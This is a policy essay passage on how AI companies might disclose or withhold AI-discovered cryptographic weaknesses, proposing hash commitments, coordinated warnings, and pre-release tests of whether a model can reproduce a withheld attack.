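Withholding a result can reveal that there is something to find. The Partnership on AI notes that even announcing a new capability may sometimes be dangerous. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that in late 2026, people pieced together clues from employees' vague social media posts and from researchers who said they had seen Anthropic's findings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes an "information vacuum" after the government's warning. People online feared that RSA was completely broken, or that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

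A company can hide an ordinary decision to withhold a result by following the same routine for every result. It could wait 30 days before publishing any paper, so that a short delay would reveal nothing. It could also post a hash of each result when the work is finished, with random characters added before hashing so that nobody could guess the contents. If it posted 700 hashes and published 695 papers, outsiders would know that it had withheld five results but not what they were about. The delay would set researchers back a month on harmless work, which matters in a fast-moving field.

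This routine can't hide a weakness in deployed cryptography for long, because users have to know which scheme to replace. For such a weakness, the company should plan the warning before it tells anyone outside the small group working on the problem. A single statement could name the affected scheme and its replacement, give a rough idea of the urgency, and leave out the method. Employees should not hint at the weakness beforehand. Naming the scheme helps an attacker, but withholding the name doesn't stop people from guessing. Within days of the December warning, unconfirmed news reports pointed to elliptic-curve cryptography, and defenders had to decide whether to believe them.

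If even the name would let a competent attacker find the method quickly, the company may have to tell operators of critical systems first and accept some rumours. The outside experts could help judge this by attempting the attack using only the draft statement.

### A published model that can repeat the discovery

A more serious gap in the clause is that a company could withhold a paper for a year but, in the same week, publish the weights of the model that wrote it. Anyone who downloaded the model could then ask it to examine the same scheme. Paragraph 2 covers only details of an attack, which the weights don't contain unless the company has trained the model on them.

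The company could close part of this gap with a seventh paragraph:

> 7. Before we release a model, we test whether it can reproduce any result we are withholding. If it can do so at a cost that likely attackers could afford, we delay or restrict the release while the result remains secret.

Suppose each attempt costs $5,000 and the model finds the weakness in three attempts out of 20. An attacker who knew where to look would spend about $33,000 on average, which a criminal group or a government could easily afford. Withholding the paper would protect users very little once the model's weights were public. If the model failed in all of 1,000 attempts, the company would have some reason to release the weights, but further training or better instructions might still enable the model to find the weakness.

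The test is itself risky because each successful attempt creates another copy of the attack. A small team should run it on isolated machines and delete the records it doesn't need. If customers can use a model only through the company's servers, the company can instead release the model and try to block this kind of request. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening such safeguards. The safeguards can fail, but the companies can repair them.

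Under paragraph 7, if a cryptographic scheme takes five years to replace, an open-weight developer might have to hold back every capable model for that long while its competitors released theirs. Few companies would accept that, and the delay would protect nobody once a competitor's model could find the same weakness. The developer should therefore run the test on rival open models too. If one of them can find the weakness, attackers probably can as well, and the developer should stop relying on secrecy and tell users how urgently they need to switch to a new scheme.
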